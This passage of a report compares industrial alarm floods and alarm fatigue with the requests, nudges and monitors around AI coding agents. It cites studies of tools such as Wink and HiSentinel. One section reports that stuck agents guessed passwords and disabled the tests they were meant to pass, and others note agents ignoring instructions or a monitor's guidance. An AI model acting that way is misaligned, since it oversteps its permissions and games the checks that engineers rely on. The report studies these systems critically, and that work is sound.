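# Alarm floods and alarm fatigue as a model for the attention cost of AI agents that interrupt engineers

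## What are alarm floods and alarm fatigue?

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms reach an operator faster than the operator can deal with them. Alarm fatigue occurs when an operator who has been exposed to many alarms starts to respond to them more slowly, less often or with less care. Both ideas belong to alarm management, the part of process engineering concerned with which alarms a refinery, chemical works or power station should have and how well they serve operators.

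The standard example of a flood is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm that morning had disrupted several units. In one unit, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons built up behind the valve, and over the next few hours the excess flowed into the drum that protects the flare, the stack where a refinery burns off waste gas. The drum overfilled, a pipe leading from it broke, and the escaping cloud caught fire.

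The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds. While acknowledging alarms and trying to keep the unit running, they missed the one for a high liquid level in the flare drum, which warned of the coming failure. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists inadequate maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and control screens that gave no overview of the process as contributing factors. HSE found that the excessive number of alarms in the emergency made the operators' response less effective, but this does not show that fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion.

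### The operator's job, and what counts as an alarm

A control-room operator runs a section of a plant from a set of screens. Automatic controllers hold temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets, while the operator monitors and adjusts the section and steps in when the controllers cannot correct a problem. An alarm signals that the operator needs to step in. On a typical panel, a light flashes and a buzzer sounds until the operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm. The buzzer then stops, and the light stays on without flashing until the process returns to normal.

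Acknowledging an alarm takes a second but doesn't fix the problem that triggered it. *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard from the IEC, divides the work of handling an alarm into detecting, diagnosing and responding to the problem. A struggling operator can keep acknowledging alarms long after losing track of what is wrong.

Formally, an alarm is a sound or visible signal that tells the operator of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, explains what each phrase in this definition rules out. A limit that only writes to a log is not an alarm, because it doesn't notify anyone. A message meant for a manager or a maintenance technician is not an alarm, because it doesn't go to the operator. A notice that a pump has stopped is also not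 an alarm if the pump was supposed to stop.

Plants most often fail to meet the last phrase, about a response. Donald Dunn and Nicholas Sands, who co-chaired the committee behind the American alarm standard, describe the widespread habit of using alarms to make operators "aware" of things in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*. They would move such notices to a separate list of alerts, for conditions that an operator should know about but need not act on. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the regulator HSE similarly asks that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

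### How alarms became almost free

Alarms used to be expensive. According to Hollifield's *The Evolution of Alarm Management* (2021), an operator's alarms before the 1990s were essentially a box of light bulbs on the wall, and someone had at least marginally justified each bulb. Panel space was limited and every alarm needed its own wiring, at about $1,000 apiece according to exida's *Should DCS Alarms Be Shown on P&IDs*.

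The distributed control system, a network of computers that runs a plant and shows it on screens, removed that cost. These systems first appeared in the 1970s, and plants around the world converted to them in the 1990s. Engineers could now create an alarm by changing a setting. Control Global's *How to succeed at alarm management* acknowledges that more alarms for less money made operation safer. But the cost of wiring, which would have been $3 million for 3,000 alarms, had also discouraged unnecessary ones, and nothing replaced that check. Hexagon's *How Did We Get in This Mess* describes systems delivered with every alarm switched on by default, and engineers who set limits by rule of thumb or personal taste. Hexagon estimates that operators went from fewer than 100 possible alarms on a wall to 2,000 to 4,000 configured ones, which went off hundreds or thousands of times a day. Hexagon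 sells alarm-management software and so has a reason to exaggerate the problem, but the increase itself is not disputed.

### Nuisance alarms

Many of the new alarms were nuisance alarms. The American standard's definition, as E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* reports it, covers an alarm that goes off excessively or unnecessarily, or that does not clear after the operator has taken the right action. Four kinds come up again and again:

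- **Chattering alarms** switch on and off repeatedly within a short time. A tank whose level sits right at the alarm limit will do this, as each ripple on the surface crosses the line. Dunn and Sands mention reported counts above 100,000 a day, and remark that an operator who acknowledges an alarm with his or her back to the console is probably dealing with a chattering one.
- **Fleeting alarms** come on and clear again quickly but do not keep repeating. A pressure that dips for two seconds whenever a large pump starts would produce one at each start, gone before anyone could act on it.
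- **Standing alarms** stay on for as long as their condition lasts. That is proper behaviour for a while. After about 24 hours engineers call the alarm stale, and Dunn and Sands count every stale alarm as a nuisance, though they concede that some colleagues disagree. Their example is an alarm that a pump is not running when the operators have turned it off on purpose. The oldest stale alarm they had heard of had been on for 13 years.
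- **Redundant alarms** report one event several times over. A pump trips, and the operator receives "motor stopped", "low flow" and "low discharge pressure", all from the same cause. Siemens (2021) lists redundant alarms among the reasons that operators ignore alarms at all.

A nuisance alarm can be accurate. It may correctly report that a tank is at its limit, a pump is off or a flow is low, but it is a nuisance if it requires no response beyond what another alarm has already prompted. The useful measure is therefore precision, meaning here the share of alarms that needed a response, which can be low even when every sensor reads correctly.

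Engineers remove such alarms by rationalisation. A team reviews each existing or proposed alarm against the plant's written principles, decides whether it is justified, and records its limit, priority, probable cause and required response. Dunn and Sands write that it is not uncommon for a review to remove half of the alarms. They add that the aim is to have the right alarms with the right settings, not to remove alarms. Still, if a review removes half of a plant's alarms, its operators have been giving a good deal of attention to alarms that the team could not justify.

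### When a flood starts and ends

*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends only when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The definition combines the wording of the American standard and the main British guide.

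The gap between the two limits prevents a flood from being recorded as repeatedly starting and ending when the alarm rate hovers around a single limit. If an operator receives 4, 12, 8, 6 and 3 alarms in five successive ten-minute periods, the flood begins in the period with 12. It continues through the periods with 8 and 6, although both are under ten, and is over in the period with 3. A single limit at ten would count only the period with 12 and miss the next twenty minutes, when the operator was probably still catching up. At Milford Haven, the 275 alarms came at about 25 times the rate that starts a flood.

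Floods tend to come when a plant is unstable, which is when operators most need alarms. Because the plant's units feed one another, a disturbance pushes many measurements past their limits at once. The IChemE Safety Centre, an industry group within Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, observes that most alarm systems fail in these conditions. According to its guidance, operators then tend to give up on the alarms and look for the cause by other means. That may well be sensible, but it leaves them without the alarm system in the kind of emergency it was built for.

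### Where the definitions come from

Most of this vocabulary comes from three documents. The oldest is EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a body of companies that run industrial plants. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued the American national standard, ANSI/ISA-18.2, in 2009. It presents alarm management as a life cycle, from a plant's written alarm philosophy through rationalisation and design to monitoring and audit. In 2014 the International Electrotechnical Commission adapted the ISA text into an international standard, IEC 62682, and tried to keep its terms consistent with EEMUA's guide and with a worksheet by NAMUR, a user association in the chemical and pharmaceutical industries.

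The ISA and IEC standards then drew on each other. InTech, ISA's magazine, reports that the international version dropped country-specific criteria, and that the ISA committee used that version as the starting point for the 2016 second edition of its own standard. The second edition of IEC 62682, published in December 2022, incorporated changes from ISA's 2016 text. EEMUA published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), and Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that the guide's terms now match those of the standards.

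The 2022 and 2024 editions are the latest in their series, but the status of the American standard is less clear. ISA planned to start work on a third edition in 2023. One seller lists ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) as current, while ANSI, the American standards institute, marks the same text as historical in its store. The 2016 edition is the most recent one with a publication date.

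Dunn and Sands led the work on both the international and American standards, and the three documents borrowed from one another. When all three agree on a definition or a limit, their agreement is therefore closer to one considered opinion, which experiments may or may not support, than to three independent findings.

### Three ways to lose an operator's attention

People use "alarm fatigue" loosely for almost any trouble with alarms. It helps to distinguish three mechanisms because they have different causes and remedies.

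**Overload** occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. If an operator needs two minutes to read, judge and answer an alarm, and one arrives every minute, then after ten minutes the operator has dealt with five and five are waiting. The backlog will keep growing even if every alarm is genuine and important, and the operator trusts them all and works as fast as possible.

**Declining response** comes from experience with alarms that needed no action. One alarm an hour overloads nobody, but if nineteen out of twenty have needed no action, the operator has good reason to expect the same of the next one. This is alarm fatigue in the strict sense. Dunn and Sands also distinguish it from overload, in which too many real alarms overwhelm the operator. In alarm fatigue, too many alarms that need no response desensitise the operator, who then fails to act when a real one comes.

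Even a rare, genuine and well-handled alarm can interrupt other work because of when it arrives. The person loses the time spent handling the alarm plus the resumption time, which is the time it takes to get back into the interrupted task. Control-room rules focus on alarm rates and nuisance alarms, which makes sense because an operator's main task is running the plant, so an alarm usually concerns the work they are already doing.

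A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Spreading a burst of alarms over half an hour relieves overload but doesn't change the share of alarms that are useless. Holding a question until the person reaches a natural break reduces the time they need to resume work, but the question may still be pointless. Milford Haven was clearly a case of overload, since 275 alarms in eleven minutes would have overwhelmed even an operator who trusted every one. We can't tell from the alarm count whether earlier nuisance alarms had also made the operators less responsive.

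### From control rooms to coding agents

Some software engineers now have a job that resembles the operator's. A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that takes a task in ordinary language, such as "fix this bug", and works through it in steps. At most steps the model makes a tool call, which is a structured instruction to open a file, change some code or run the tests. The surrounding software carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. A session is one continuous stretch of work between an engineer and an agent, and its trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and results.

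Much of this happens without the engineer. Occasionally the agent stops to ask a question or get approval for a command, or a monitoring system pauses it. A request is any such interruption that calls for the engineer's attention. Monitoring systems such as Wink can also send a correction, called a nudge, directly to the agent without the engineer seeing it.

Agents' requests resemble the software alarms of the 1990s in that a developer can add another approval prompt with almost no effort, but an engineer has to spend attention answering it. Many requests would not qualify as alarms under the strict definition, because a prompt before a routine command does not indicate an abnormal condition. An agent that needs approval also generally stops, whereas a refinery keeps running while an alarm waits. And the engineer may be deep in other work when the request arrives, so interruption is a larger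 concern than in a control room.

Engineers add requests to an agent's session to save attention, so that nobody has to watch every step. The question is whether the rules and experiments of alarm management predict when requests will instead wear down that attention, and how to measure the loss.

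## What does a course-correction system ask of the engineer?

Wink is a program that watches a coding agent and corrects it when it goes wrong. Meta built it for its own engineers' coding agents, and *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it performed in thousands of real sessions. Although the engineer never sees the corrections, they affect how often the engineer has to step in, and they sometimes lead the agent to stop and ask the engineer for input.

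### What Wink looks for

Meta's engineers use the agent through a code editor extension, where they can mark its work with "Like" or "Dislike". Nanda and colleagues read hundreds of the disliked trajectories and sorted the problems into three classes. In specification drift, the agent doesn't follow an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mostly loops, such as reading the same unchanged file repeatedly. In a tool call failure, the agent keeps calling a tool incorrectly, for instance with a missing argument, despite the error message.

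To find out how common these problems were outside the disliked sessions, the team ran language-model classifiers over about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of ordinary use. The classifiers flagged at least one misbehaviour in 29.2% of them. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16% of trajectories, had tool call failures in 14%, made unrequested changes in 6.6% and got stuck in loops in 5.2%. These add up to more than 29.2% because some trajectories had several problems. The team required at least 80% precision from its classifiers, so up to one flag in five could be wrong.

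A better model can reduce some failures without reducing others. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of trajectories with failures to follow instructions fell from 18.7% to 13.2%, but the share with loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

### How a nudge reaches the agent

Every few steps, the software around the agent sends the trajectory so far to an observer, another language model, which checks it for the known misbehaviours. If the observer finds one, it returns the class of misbehaviour, its reasoning and instructions for getting back on course. The agent keeps working while the observer runs. After each action, the software checks for a reply from the observer and inserts any correction into the agent's context as a system reminder before the next step.

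In one of Meta's examples, an engineer told the agent to review some code with a particular review tool in its thorough mode. The agent instead started collecting and reading the changes itself. Wink's nudge repeated the instruction with the right settings, and the agent ran the tool and finished the task.

The observer never makes the agent wait, so its guidance can arrive too late. Nanda and colleagues saw cases in which the agent had already recovered by then.

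Other systems differ mainly in what triggers the correction. According to *PAUSE* (2026), SWE-PRM reviews a recent stretch of the trajectory at intervals, while LivePlan requests advice only when it detects fixed signals such as repetition or stagnation. PAUSE itself gives guidance once, at the agent's first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong.

### How well the nudges work

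Nanda and colleagues collected 10,554 trajectories in which Wink had sent at least one nudge. They used a language model to judge whether the agent recovered, based on the steps before the nudge, the nudge and the next 15 steps. An agent counted as recovered if the misbehaviour did not come back and the work clearly moved forward. Agents recovered in 90.9% of the trajectories with a single nudge and in 79.1% of those with several. In a sample of the failures, the most common reason was that the agent had ignored the guidance (37%).

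The 91% doesn't measure the effect of the nudge, because some agents would have recovered anyway and there is no comparison group to show how many. Splitting the trajectories by number of nudges also creates a selection effect. If the first nudge fails, Wink is likely to send another, which moves that trajectory out of the single-nudge group and raises that group's success rate.

A fairer comparison comes from a shadow test, in which Wink checked all live traffic every five steps but withheld corrections from a random part of it. The observer flagged misbehaviour in 18.6% of 3,864 checks without correction and in 15.1% of 4,168 checks with it, a relative fall of about a fifth. This may understate the effect of a correction, which can't prevent the flag that triggers it, only later ones. But the reported p-value of 0.00003 comes from a test that treats every check as independent, although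 each trajectory contributed five or six. The p-value therefore overstates the certainty of the result, though the direction is believable.

The team also ran a 15-day A/B test with Wink switched on for half of the production traffic. Tokens per session, a measure of how much text the models processed, fell by 5.3% (p = 0.003). The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Engineer interventions per session fell by 4.2% (p = 0.014). Execution time fell by 4.3%, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.073).

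The 4.2% and the 91% recovery rate measure different things. Engineers step in for many reasons that a monitor can't address. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) grouped 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by cause. In 32% the person was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% they had changed the requirements midway. A monitor that sees only the trajectory can remind the agent of an instruction, but it can't supply a fact that only the engineer knows.

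### Why a nudge is not an alarm

An alarm has to reach the operator. exida notes that a plant can set a limit that triggers an automatic control action without the limit being an alarm. Wink's nudges are like those automatic actions, because they are system reminders that only the agent receives. They don't take the engineer's attention, just as a valve that opens by itself when the pressure rises doesn't take the operator's. They therefore can't cause an alarm flood or alarm fatigue in the engineer, however many Wink sends.

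Nanda and colleagues write in their conclusion that a nudge about specification drift can lead the agent to end its turn and ask for the engineer's input before continuing. They call the resulting increase in user turns "not ideal" but consider the corrections justified. An agent that has strayed from its instructions may well need to ask what the engineer meant. A system designed to spare the engineer therefore also creates some new interruptions, and the paper gives no figure for how many.

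### Three counts under one name

"Interventions per session" could count the monitor's nudges to the agent, the agent's requests to the engineer, or the engineer's corrections of the agent. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a login page. The monitor nudges the agent twice. The agent asks for approval three times and asks one question about the desired behaviour. The engineer interrupts once, to point out that the agent is editing the wrong file. The session then has two nudges, four requests and one correction. Nudges use computing time, requests take the engineer's attention at a moment the agent picks, and a correction shows that the engineer was already paying attention and saw a problem.

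Nanda and colleagues use "intervention" for the monitor's nudges and "engineer intervention" for what people do, but they never state how they count engineer interventions. They call engineer intervention "a direct measure of human oversight required" and write of less need for human correction, which suggests that they mean corrections by engineers. But a count of all the messages an engineer sends after the first would also include answers to the agent's questions.

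If the count includes answers, the 4.2% fall already accounts for any extra questions that Wink provoked, but if it covers only corrections, those questions could have increased during the test without affecting the result. Anthropic reports that human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but this figure is ambiguous in the same way because Anthropic gives no counting rule either.

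How far apart the counts can lie is clear from Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, who collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5%. They pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Someone who measured the burden by the agent's questions would find it tiny, and someone who counted pushback would find it in nearly every second turn. (A language model labelled the pushback, and the developers were early adopters, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other groups.)

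Studies disagree even on whether Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does, whereas Baumann and colleagues found the reverse.

The engineer's count should also exclude requests between agents. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated six programs and escalated 125 problems. Another agent, standing in for the user, settled 96 of them and passed the other 29 to a human. The human spent roughly five minutes on each intervention, so a log that counted all 125 escalations would greatly overstate the demand on the human's time.

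### A monitor that can stop and ask

HiSentinel, from September 2026, makes requests part of the design. Its creators, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, wanted to catch a bad action before the agent carries it out. Wink reads what has already happened, while HiSentinel examines each proposed action first and chooses among three responses:

- Allow lets the action go ahead.
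- Redirect holds the action back and gives the agent corrective feedback, after which the agent proposes something else. Nobody has to be there.
- Hard-pause stops the agent and puts a question to a human, for information, permission or a preference that the agent can't get elsewhere. The agent stays stopped until the answer comes.

In this report's terms, a redirect is a nudge and a hard-pause is a request. The hard part is telling which situations warrant either. For the training data, a language model labelled points in recorded trajectories where a monitor should have stepped in. Human reviewers then checked 2,252 of these candidates, much as a plant rationalises its alarms, and rejected 570 (25.3%). Many of the rejected candidates involved imperfect actions the agent could recover from or problems it was already fixing, and some pauses came before anyone needed the missing information.

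With HiSentinel, an agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 repair tasks, up from 15. On 100 tasks with important details removed, its success rate rose from 23% to 33%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 60% to 66% on the first set and from 58% to 61% on the second.

Zhao and colleagues also judged each of HiSentinel's 242 interventions in Qwen3-Coder's 50 repair tasks, rating 109 as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. SWE-PRM did far worse in the same setting, where 3 of its 284 interventions were beneficial. Still, HiSentinel intervened nearly five times per task, and more than half of its interventions did not help.

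Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the agent or the engineer has to deal with the useless interventions. Zhao and colleagues argue that missing a necessary intervention is worse than raising a false one, because an agent can sometimes recognise a low-risk false alarm and carry on, whereas a missed error goes ahead. This is reasonable for redirects, which take the agent some extra computation. It's much less convincing for pauses, where a person has to read the question, work out the context and answer. The tally of 242 does not separate redirects from pauses.

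In the experiments, a language model with access to the full task description played the user and gave the shortest answer that the description supported. It was always available and had no other work. A fixed budget and a waiting period between interventions limited how often HiSentinel could step in. The results show that answers can help an agent finish its task, but they don't measure how much of a real engineer's attention it would take to provide them.

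### Some requests are worth having

An agent can ask for help too rarely. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents tasks that they could not complete without outside help, such as fixing a bug in a folder that they had no permission to change. In 98.6% of runs with such a barrier, the agent gathered enough evidence to know that it was stuck, but a third of the runs continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

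Once the agents had a tool for handing the problem to a human, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, though in a few cases the agent handed off a problem it would have recovered from. An engineer would surely rather get a handoff message than discover an hour later that the agent had been trying to break into a read-only folder. Nearly all the messages named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had done and checked, so the engineer would have to reconstruct the rest.

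Developers want some interruptions too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for stepping in, also at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A well-timed question might have prevented some of those corrections. An extra request can therefore be worthwhile if it prevents a correction, but a total that combines the two would hide this.

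Requests also differ in what they demand. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a cost for each question:

cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

Reading effort and avoidability each add between 0 and 1 to a question's score. Reading effort is higher when a question is hard to understand and answer. Avoidability is higher when the agent could have looked up the answer or the user had already given it. A clear question that only the user can answer scores little more than 1, while a confusing and avoidable one scores close to 3. When two conversations had the same number of questions and human raters saw a difference in effort, they picked the higher-scoring conversation as more work 75% of the time. The measure leaves out confirmations that the rules of the task require, so it would not capture the burden of compulsory approval prompts.

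### How far requests resemble alarms

The control-room term "prompt" fits much of what an agent sends better than "alarm" does. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, from exida, describes a prompt as a notification that needs a timely response but is part of normal operation, such as a request to grant an authorisation. A system waiting for the operator's input is not raising an alarm either. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers prompts separately, along with notifications to people other than operators.

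An approval request fits the definition of a prompt almost exactly, and so do most of the other reasons Anthropic found for Claude Code's stops. In 35% of stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it sought to clarify a vague request. The closest equivalent to a true alarm would be a warning that a running agent is doing damage.

The alarm research is still relevant, because an engineer who has approved forty harmless commands may treat the next one much as an operator treats a chattering alarm, whatever the standards call the prompt. But the limits on alarm rates count only alarms, so applying them to prompts requires further argument. The table compares the main concepts, using the IEC 62682 definitions in the documentation of the OPC Foundation, which maintains a standard for exchanging plant data.

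| In the control room | Nearest match in an agent session | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Warning or pause because the agent is misbehaving | A paused agent does no further damage while it waits |
| Prompt | Approval request or clarifying question | The engineer may be busy with unrelated work |
| Automatic control action | Nudge or redirect | A nudge can lead the agent to ask a question |
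| Nuisance alarm | Request that needed no answer from the engineer | Even a pointless request may block the agent until someone answers |
| Chattering alarm | Repeated approval requests for near-identical commands | The agent waits for an answer before it repeats itself |
| Stale alarm | Request that nobody has answered for a long time | The alarm marks a lasting condition; the request may only mark a stopped agent |
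| Alarm flood | Burst of requests from several agents | One agent that waits for answers can hardly cause it |
| Allowable response time | How long the engineer can leave a request | Usually no physical deadline |
| Alarm rate per operator | Requests per engineer, over all sessions | Published figures are often per session |
| Suppression | Automatic approval | The engineer can switch off a whole class of requests alone |

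The clearest difference is that plant alarms can cascade. One fault can set off many alarms, and the standard has a term for the first of them, the first-out alarm. An agent that stops at each question can't produce a cascade, because the engineer's pace limits the rate. If it works for a minute between questions and the engineer takes a minute to answer, there will be five requests in ten minutes, however badly the task is going. That protection weakens when one person runs several agents, since a single expired password could stop six of them at the same time. A count per session is therefore a poor measure of overload. An engineer's request rate should include every request that reaches that engineer, just as an operator's alarm rate includes every alarm that reaches that operator.

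Alarms also tend to have stricter deadlines than an agent's questions. The allowable response time of an alarm is the longest the operator can take to act and still avoid the consequence, and it depends on how fast a tank fills or a reactor heats up. A waiting agent mostly loses time, so the engineer can often finish a paragraph or a test before answering, whereas an operator who did so might lose the unit. A late answer to an agent is therefore hard to interpret, because a delay that may be a sign of fatigue in a control room may just mean that the engineer sensibly decided to spend twenty minutes finishing something first.

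Answering alarms is part of an operator's job, but an engineer usually has other work to do, and an agent's question adds to it. Supervision is demanding even without these questions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the respondents both agreed that agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes or checking unfamiliar code, as very or extremely demanding.

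Finally, an engineer can turn off the requests. Operators can suppress individual alarms under set procedures, but the current ISA and IEC standards no longer include a general option to disable them. Claude Code users can turn on automatic approval, and Anthropic found that new users do so in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users in over 40%. Some will have good reason to trust the agent, and others may be tired of clicking. In both cases the log contains fewer requests per session, which on its own looks like an improvement.

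## How many alarms can one operator handle?

A count of alarms or requests is useful only if we know how many are too many. Alarm management has two standard limits, one for when a plant is running steadily and a higher one for an upset, the disturbed period after a failure such as a pump trip. Both date from the first edition of EEMUA's guide in 1999, and ISA later adopted similar figures.

### The published limits

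*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces the EEMUA figures below from that first edition. The ISA figures come from *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* (Hollifield) and *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016). Hollifield and VanCamp are both members of the committee behind the standard. All the figures count new alarms that reach one operator.

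| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, average per ten minutes | Under 1: very likely acceptable<br>1 to 2: manageable<br>5 to 10: likely over-demanding<br>Over 10: very likely unacceptable | About 1 (150 a day): likely acceptable<br>About 2 (300 a day): the most an operator can manage |
| Upset, alarms in ten minutes | Under 10: should be manageable<br>20 to 100: hard to cope with<br>Over 100: definitely excessive | No more than 10 in any ten minutes |
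| Share of time in flood | No figure in these tables | Under 1% |

EEMUA's guidance doesn't cover the ranges between 2 and 5 and between 10 and 20, which Reising and Montgomery labeled "possibly" over-demanding and "possibly" hard to cope with, respectively. According to EEMUA's most quoted figure, fewer than ten alarms after an upset should be manageable, but they may be difficult if several need a complex response. Above 100, EEMUA expected operators to abandon the alarm system. The current edition of the guide still treats workload in steady and abnormal operation separately, and EEMUA now sorts alarm systems into four states, from robust to overloaded.

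A plant can meet the limit on its average alarm rate and still overload its operator. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, or 0.96 every ten minutes, which is within the strictest limit for steady running. But 118 of that week's alarms came in one 40-minute flood and 134 in another lasting 30 minutes. If an operator can handle ten alarms every ten minutes, 182 of the alarms in these floods probably went unanswered. The floods took up only 0.7% of the week, so the plant would also have met the 1% limit on time in flood. Only the rule against more than ten alarms in any ten minutes would have revealed the problem.

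According to VanCamp, these targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that sat on the committees, and need more research on human performance to validate them. None of the numbers originally came from an experiment, but two lines of research have since tested the upset limit.

### Forty-nine seconds per alarm

After EEMUA published its limit of ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset, people in the industry questioned whether it was appropriate. Reising, Downs and Bayn investigated this in 2004. According to Reising and Montgomery, the three researchers used video recordings of operators dealing with upsets in realistic simulator training. They noted how operators responded to alarms, how often they made each response and how long it took, and used this to calculate an average handling time of about 49 seconds per alarm.

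Nobody can work flat out for long, so they added a rule from earlier research on mental workload, which suggests keeping people busy for no more than 80% of the time available. Ten minutes is 600 seconds, of which 80% is 480:

alarms in ten minutes = (600 × 0.8) ÷ 49 = 9.8

Each alarm needs about one minute of the operator's time (49 ÷ 0.8 = 61 seconds). A second modelling analysis in the same study supported the limit.

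The calculation came five years after the limit, so it supports the number but was not the basis for it. The close match is partly luck, since a ceiling of 90% would give 11 and a handling time of 60 seconds would give 8. The calculation does establish that ten alarms in ten minutes is about right for operators using the displays and practices of the time.

The 20% of slack also limits delays when alarms arrive at uneven intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and each takes exactly 49 seconds to handle. By the standard formula for such queues, a new alarm waits 98 seconds on average if the operator is busy 80% of the time, and nearly eight minutes if the operator is busy 95% of the time. These are long-run averages, and a short flood may end before the queue gets that long. Overload therefore begins as a growing delay, before the operator runs out of time.

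At 49 seconds per alarm, the steady-running limits of one and two alarms every ten minutes would take up 8% and 16% of an operator's time. An operator could plainly handle more, but these limits protect the rest of the job. Hollifield justifies them by saying that an operator can generally handle one alarm in ten minutes without significantly sacrificing other duties. The higher limit reflects how much a person can do when alarms are nearly the whole job.

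Handling times also vary widely around the average. Hollifield's example of a slow alarm is a high level in a tank with three inlets and three outlets. One or more of the six flows could be the cause, so the operator has to compare the trends of all six with what they should be at that moment, and may manage only a few such alarms in an hour. If a pump has stopped, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can handle several such alarms in ten minutes. Hollifield concludes that ten alarms in ten minutes is possible only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

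The formula counts 49 seconds spent finding out that nothing is wrong the same as 49 seconds spent preventing an accident. The result is how many alarms an operator has time to handle, and it doesn't account for how operators change once they have learned that most alarms are false.

### What real control rooms achieve

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, investigated whether plants could meet the limits. Its members supplied 90 monthly sets of alarm data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. Reising and Montgomery found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and a median of 1.77. About a third of the consoles averaged less than one, and about a quarter averaged between one and two. An earlier HSE survey had found an average of about five.

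Two problems bias these figures in opposite directions. The members could not separate steady running from upsets, so the averages include some floods and are too high as a measure of normal operation. But the members also admitted that their better consoles were over-represented, because those were the ones with data available. The industry average was probably higher than 2.3, though the benchmark shows that a plant can get below one.

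The consoles did worse during upsets. All 37 exceeded ten alarms in ten minutes at least once. Two peaked at only 11 to 20, possibly because they had no serious upset while the consortium was collecting data. Twenty-four had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period. A decade later, VanCamp described peaks above 250 as common in poorly performing systems.

If every console exceeds a limit, the limit may be too strict, or operators may regularly get more alarms than they can handle. The benchmark can't show which, because the consortium counted alarms but did not record how operators responded. Its members also complained that the limits were "devoid of context", because EEMUA had given the same figures for every console, regardless of its level of automation, the complexity of the unit or the number of control loops.

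### Students on a simulated pipeline

The Center for Operator Performance, an Ohio consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, commissioned Louisiana State University to find the alarm rate at which people start to do worse. David Strobhar, who works with the centre, and Craig Harvey of the university summarised the first two experiments in *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* (Chemical Processing, 2011).

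Uhack (2010) reported the first experiment in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*. The 39 volunteers, students of engineering and construction management, ran a simulated liquid pipeline through ten scenarios. Five scenarios used a chronological display, which lists alarms in order of arrival, and five used a categorical display, which groups them by priority. The alarm rates were 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in ten minutes. Uhack measured how quickly the students acknowledged and responded to each alarm, and whether their response was right.

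Response time did not change between one and ten alarms. At twenty it rose by a statistically significant amount, and Uhack describes the overall drop in performance as severe. One would expect this pattern from overload, because until a backlog forms, a higher alarm rate only uses up the operator's idle time and does not affect response times.

No scenario had a rate between ten and twenty alarms in ten minutes, so the breaking point could lie anywhere in that range. A person who spent 49 seconds on each alarm, with no slack, would run out of time at about twelve alarms in ten minutes, which is within the range. But any handling time between 30 and 60 seconds would also give a limit within the range, and the students were not doing the same work as the operators in the video recordings.

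### Professionals at higher rates

The first experiment had shown no effect below ten alarms per ten minutes, so the second started at 15. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. Each run lasted an hour instead of ten minutes, and the mix of alarms was more realistic. The students in the first experiment had seen equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, while the operators saw 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low, the proportions that EEMUA and ISA recommend.

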